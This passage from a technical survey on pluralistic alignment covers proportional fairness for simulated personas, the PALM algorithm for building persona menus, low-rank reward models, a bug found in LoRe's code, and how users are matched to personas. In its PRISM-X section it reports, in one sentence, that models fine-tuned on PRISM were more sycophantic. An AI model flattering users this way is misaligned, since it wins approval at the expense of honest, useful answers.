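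Like extended justified representation, this form of fairness can reduce coverage. In one of the paper's examples, $k=3$, four people share one point, and two others each have their own. The clustering method *k*-means selects one answer at each of the three points, so everybody has a perfect match. This violates mPJR+, which entitles the four people to two of the three places because they are two-thirds of the group. Giving them two makes sense when a model is summarising opinion in proportion, but on a menu the second persona would be a duplicate, and one of the other two people would lose theirs.

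The guarantee for real people depends on several assumptions about the simulations.

- A person's liking for an answer depends only on the angle between two vectors, one for the person's preferences on that question and one for the answer. The reward is the cosine of this angle, and every person has some possible answer that matches them perfectly.
- Every simulation's answer lies within an angle $\alpha$ of the real person's preferences.
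- To avoid running every simulation, a cheaper model predicts where each answer would lie, with an error of at most $\eta$.
- The simulated people are a random sample of the population.

Under the first three assumptions, if every member of a large enough group is within an angle $\beta$ of some unselected answer, the group gets its share of selected answers within $\beta+2\alpha+4\eta$ of at least one member. For example, if $\beta=20°$, $\alpha=15°$ and $\eta=5°$, this bound is 70°. The unselected answer would have given every member a reward of at least 0.94, but each selected answer in the group's share is only guaranteed to give at least one member a reward of 0.34 or more.

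Extending the result from a sample to a whole population requires relatively few people, but it weakens the guarantee further. Even with perfect simulations and no prediction error, the guaranteed angle becomes $4\beta$, and a group must exceed its normal share by a margin $\varepsilon$. Kraiczy and colleagues report that about 9,000 simulations would be enough for eight billion people with $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$, but their formula gives about 16,000 for those settings and about 9,000 for $\varepsilon=0.04$.

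The experiments simulated both 310 participants in an online discussion of US campus protests and Reddit users who judge other people's conflicts. For every $k$ from 3 to 10, the method met the fairness condition on more questions than *k*-means or random selection did. Its success rate fell as $k$ rose, perhaps because a larger $k$ entitles smaller groups to a place, and prediction errors affect small groups more.

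These experiments measured only how well the selected simulations represented the other simulations. The researchers had no data on how the real people would have rated the answers, so they assumed $\alpha$ was zero. Earlier results give reasons to doubt that assumption, since personas often drift towards the starting model's usual replies and give too narrow a range of answers. If simulations of devout people reply in secular terms, the algorithm will accurately represent a population more secular than the real one. The errors may also be larger for some groups than for others, which Kraiczy and colleagues leave as an open problem. Researchers could test this by asking the sampled people to rate answers from their own simulation and from other people's simulations, then comparing the results between groups.

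## How many personas are needed and whether users find theirs

A menu can pass every voting test and still give many users a persona far worse than one the starting model could have provided. To measure this, let $u_i(p)$ be how much user $i$ likes persona $p$, $\mathcal{R}$ the reachable set and $M$ the menu. The user's loss is

$$L_i(M)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{R}}u_i(p)-\max_{p\in M}u_i(p).$$

Suppose each persona has two scores from 0 to 1, one for comfort and one for practical advice. The menu has two personas, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A user who weights the two scores equally gets 0.5 from either. If the starting model can also reach (0.7, 0.7), that user could have had 0.7, so the loss is 0.2. A user who puts weight $w$ on comfort and $1-w$ on practical advice gets $0.1+0.8\max(w,1-w)$ from the menu, so everyone with $w$ between 0.25 and 0.75 loses something. If $w$ is spread evenly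 between 0 and 1 across users, the average loss is 0.05.

Two badly placed personas can be no better than one. A menu with only the persona at (0.7, 0.7) has the same average and largest loss as the menu with both, although the largest loss now falls on the users with strong preferences.

Training one model on everybody's choices may not even find the best single persona. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. Type A values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Type B reverses these values, and type C values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. DPO, the preference-training method described earlier, favours the medium summary because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with each alternative.

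| Menu | Loss, type A | Loss, type B | Loss, type C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Short | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Short and long | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here, a second persona removes most of the loss. With real personas, a search finds only part of the reachable set, so the measured loss may be lower than the true loss.

### Building a menu for every set of weights

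Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, developed an algorithm called PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs) that builds a menu with a limit on this loss. It assumes that $d$ fixed reward functions measure everything users care about, and that users differ only in the weights they give them. The weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The value of persona $p$ to a user with weights $w$ is

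$$J_w(p)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j\,r_j(p)-f(p),$$

where $r_j(p)$ is the persona's average score on reward $j$ and $f(p)$ is an optional penalty for moving away from the starting model. The algorithm has three stages.

1. **Grid.** PALM scales each set of weights so that the largest is 1. Each of the others can be 0 or one of the values $\alpha,\ \alpha(1+\mu_0),\ \alpha(1+\mu_0)^2$ and so on, up to 1. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Small weights are closer together than large ones because a move from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles a reward's importance, while a move from 0.5 to 0.55 hardly matters.
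2. **Lazy search.** Making a persona for every grid point would cost too much, so PALM makes one only where it can't show that an existing persona is good enough.
3. **Pruning.** PALM removes personas that the others make unnecessary, using a greedy method like the one for choosing a menu by approval votes.

The lazy search relies on the best achievable value being a convex function of the weights. At a point between two sets of weights, this value can't exceed the corresponding weighted average of the best values at those two. In the example above, the search might first make personas for the users who care only about comfort or only about practical advice. The best value for each is 0.9, so an evenly weighted user could get at most 0.9. The existing personas give that user only 0.5, so PALM makes a new persona, the one at (0.7, 0.7).

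Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are halfway between the even weights and comfort alone. The best possible value at these weights is at most 0.8, the average of 0.7 and 0.9, and an existing persona already gives 0.7. The shortfall is therefore at most 12.5%, and no other weights allow a larger one. With a tolerance of 15%, the search can stop after three personas.

### A weak guarantee and small menus

PALM's theorem has two parameters, $\mu$ and $\alpha$, with a third of $\mu$ going to each stage. For every set of weights, the menu contains a persona whose value is at least

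$$(1-2\mu)\,\mathrm{opt}_w-3d\alpha R_{\max}-2\mu f_{\max},$$

where $\mathrm{opt}_w$ is the best achievable value for those weights, $R_{\max}$ is the largest total of absolute rewards that any persona achieves, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty. The number of personas is at most

$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac1\alpha\right)^{d-1}.$$

With $\mu=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this is about 96 personas for two rewards and 6,900 for three.

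Even 96 personas guarantee very little at these settings. With two rewards and no penalty, the theorem guarantees a value of $0.4\,\mathrm{opt}_w-0.6R_{\max}$. If rewards can't be negative, $\mathrm{opt}_w$ is at most $R_{\max}$, so this value is below zero and any persona would meet it. Reducing the errors to 10% of $\mathrm{opt}_w$ plus 5% of $R_{\max}$ raises the limit to about 1,150 personas.

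The experiments used far smaller menus. The researchers fine-tuned models for two of the tasks and, for the other two, mixed the outputs of existing models as they generated text. The table shows the largest menu for each task. The last two columns give the largest percentage loss over 20 to 200 test weights, compared with a persona made specially for each weight.

| Rewards | Grid points | Personas made | Menu | Largest loss, PALM | Largest loss, evenly spaced weights |
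|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, helpfulness | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness, safety | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Four of 19 qualities | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

The first few additions to a menu helped most. For helpfulness and safety, the largest loss fell from 44% with one persona to 5% with two and 1.6% with three.

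Evenly spaced reward weights can produce a redundant persona. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the persona with equal weights replied almost exactly like the one trained for a single reward. PALM's weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 gave a clearly different answer.

These results support small menus better than the theorem does, but they have limits. Kim and colleagues tuned the tolerances without enforcing all of the theorem's conditions, so its guarantee doesn't automatically apply to these menus. The evenly spaced menus also had a smaller budget, because they were given only as many personas as each menu needed. A percentage loss also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the two-score example, a loss of 0.2 out of 0.7 is 29%, but adding 1 to every score would reduce it to 12% without changing any reply.

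### Values missing from the reward list

In these experiments, all the scores came from reward models except those for brevity, which came from a formula. Nobody asked users whether the menu suited them. PALM also guarantees nothing about values missing from its list. Suppose the rewards are helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and a grieving user wants a religious reply. Every persona on the menu might score 0.1 on religious comfort even though the starting model could reach 0.9. The loss PALM computes would still be near zero, because none of its rewards measures religious comfort.

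Non-negative weights also can't represent someone who dislikes a quality that others want. A user who finds jokes offensive after a death can give humour a weight of zero, but that would only express indifference to it. To capture the dislike, the developer would have to add a separate reward for seriousness.

People can also disagree about what a reward's name means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of what PRISM participants wrote about their preferences, found conflicting definitions of even widely shared values such as truthfulness. A single truthfulness reward would not distinguish between people who define truthfulness differently.

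### How many dimensions people's choices have

Low-rank reward models learn the rewards from people's choices instead of fixing them in advance. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared functions, as in the latent dimensions described earlier. The number of functions is the model's rank.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that adding functions beyond about six improved predictions of users' choices less and less. The test used prompts from PRISM and 40 answers per user. The method needs different users to judge the same prompts, but PRISM's participants didn't rate one another's, so language models playing the participants supplied the overlapping answers. The figure of six may therefore reflect simulated people, who tend to vary in fewer ways, more than real ones. The limit of 40 answers also favours a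 low number, since each extra function adds another weight to estimate.

Studies of real choices have found much less individual structure. *LoRe* (2025), an earlier low-rank method, seemed to predict choices very accurately, but *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found a bug in LoRe's published code. The code formatted chosen replies as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply from its punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy on new choices from about 98% to 59%.

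Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and an individual part. They fitted the model to 200 people from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons. The shared part was about 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting new choices than an existing reward model, which was right 64% of the time. Removing the individual parts changed accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the uncertainty of 0.19. The individual parts gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

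The method can detect strong individual preferences. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But in tests with made-up users, the method matched only about half of them to their own preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that it could miss weaker preferences. It also uses a reward model trained on general preferences to describe each reply, and that description may leave out differences that matter to a minority.

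*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It asked 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years later, to compare four models without knowing which was which. People preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM to both a generic model and one prompted with their personal details. However, tuning on each person's own data was only marginally better than tuning on everyone's. The fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic and wordier, so part of their appeal may have had little to do with values.

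### What this implies for menu size and minorities

These studies don't give a reliable number of dimensions, and the number of personas needed can differ from it. If people differ on six dimensions but fall into four tight groups, four personas may be enough. If every combination of high and low occurs, there are $2^6=64$ types. PALM's limit for six rewards, at the settings used above, is about 1.5 billion. The limit grows much more slowly if each user cares about only a few rewards, since six rewards form only 15 pairs.

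Average accuracy is also a poor guide to what small minorities need. Suppose 1% of people want religious replies and religion comes up in a tenth of their comparisons. A new dimension that raises accuracy on those comparisons from 50% to 90% would raise overall accuracy by only $0.01\times0.1\times40=0.04$ percentage points. That is too small to detect in the experiment on Community Alignment, yet these people might have the largest losses. A study should publish the losses of the worst-off 1% and 5% of users alongside the average.

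A high coverage target can still leave a small group uncovered. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for small sets of rankings that explain about 89,000 votes on LMArena. They counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking gave the winner a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the site's single ranking. However, a set of rankings can meet a 95% target without covering any votes from a group that casts 4% of them.

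The 96% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the data don't identify voters and the researchers treated every vote as a separate user. Any ranking and its exact reverse could together cover nearly every vote, even if people had voted at random, because one of the two predicts the winner whichever model wins. To find out how many personas people need, researchers have to check whether the same persona suits a person across many messages.

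A developer could avoid deciding how many personas to make by giving every user their own. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) analyses mathematically how a few models can serve many users. In its analysis, giving each user a model removes the error from having too few models, but not the error from having too little data about each user. Storage is no longer much of an obstacle. The system in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) learns eight numbers per user and shares everything else, while a private adapter requires 4.19 million. The system also outperformed the alternatives on six personalisation tasks. But a developer can't have people test a million personas thoroughly before release, as they could with five.

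### Matching users to personas

So far the loss has assumed that every user ends up with the best persona on the menu. In practice, software may choose for them, or they may keep the default. If user $i$ gets persona $p_j$ with probability $q_{ij}$, the expected loss is

$$\underbrace{L_i(M)}_{\text{from the menu}}+\underbrace{\max_{p\in M}u_i(p)-\sum_j q_{ij}\,u_i(p_j)}_{\text{from matching}}.$$

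Adding the persona at (0.7, 0.7) to the two-persona menu removes the evenly weighted user's loss of 0.2 from the first part. But if the software keeps sending that user to one of the original two personas, the same 0.2 reappears in the second part, and measured coverage has risen without helping the user.

Poor matching can make a larger menu worse than a single persona. Suppose three equally common types of user put weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on comfort, and the menu has a persona for each type. When the software picks the wrong persona, it is equally likely to pick either of the other two.

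| How users get a persona | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always the best match | 0.78 |
| Best match 75% of the time | 0.70 |
| Everyone gets (0.7, 0.7) | 0.70 |
| At random | 0.57 |

The software has to be right three times in four just to equal a menu of one.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict from a user's profile which of two replies the user would prefer, a skill that such software needs. They built 288 profiles by combining 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as for short or long replies. GPT-4o wrote replies to 24 prompts on subjects such as the importance of family. Six models then chose one reply from each pair, where the two replies differed in values, style or both.

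With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. The 99% figure is high by design, because the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant statements. Those statements were therefore sufficient, and the models failed with full profiles because they didn't find or use them. The result doesn't mean that a few facts can predict real people's choices that accurately. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current, and newer ones may handle long profiles better.

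With five personas, the right one has to beat four others. If each comparison were independent and 75% accurate, it would win all four only 32% of the time. Errors may also fall more heavily on some users, because the models tended to choose secular replies when they had no user profile. When a user's values and style preferences pointed to different replies, and nothing indicated which mattered more, the models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points. A system that used such models to assign personas could match a devout user who likes short answers with a terse secular persona.

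One remedy is to give the software fewer records of the user's past behaviour. *Less Is Personal* (2026) starts with an empty profile for each request, adds one record at a time, and stops when further records no longer seem worth including.

Another way is to ask users directly. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question to reduce the uncertainty about a user's weights as much as possible, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a trial with 28 volunteers, people preferred replies personalized from 15 answers to GPT-4o's standard replies 67% of the time (95% interval 57–77%). The shared functions came from simulated preferences about qualities such as length and formality, so the trial provides little evidence about values. Participants in *PRISM-X* also viewed being asked more favourably than having software infer their preferences from their demographics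 or chat history.

Any test of matching users to personas needs real users, because matching depends on individual judgements. When Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, the simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow.

A company that offers personality presets could run such a test with a few hundred users. Each user would write several messages and rate every persona's replies without knowing which persona wrote which reply. The software would then choose a persona for each user, using only the information it would normally have. On a new set of messages, users would rate the software's choice, the most popular persona and the persona they had rated highest. The new messages matter because the highest of several noisy ratings is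 partly luck. If the software's choices score no better than the most popular persona, the company should make that persona the default and let users switch.
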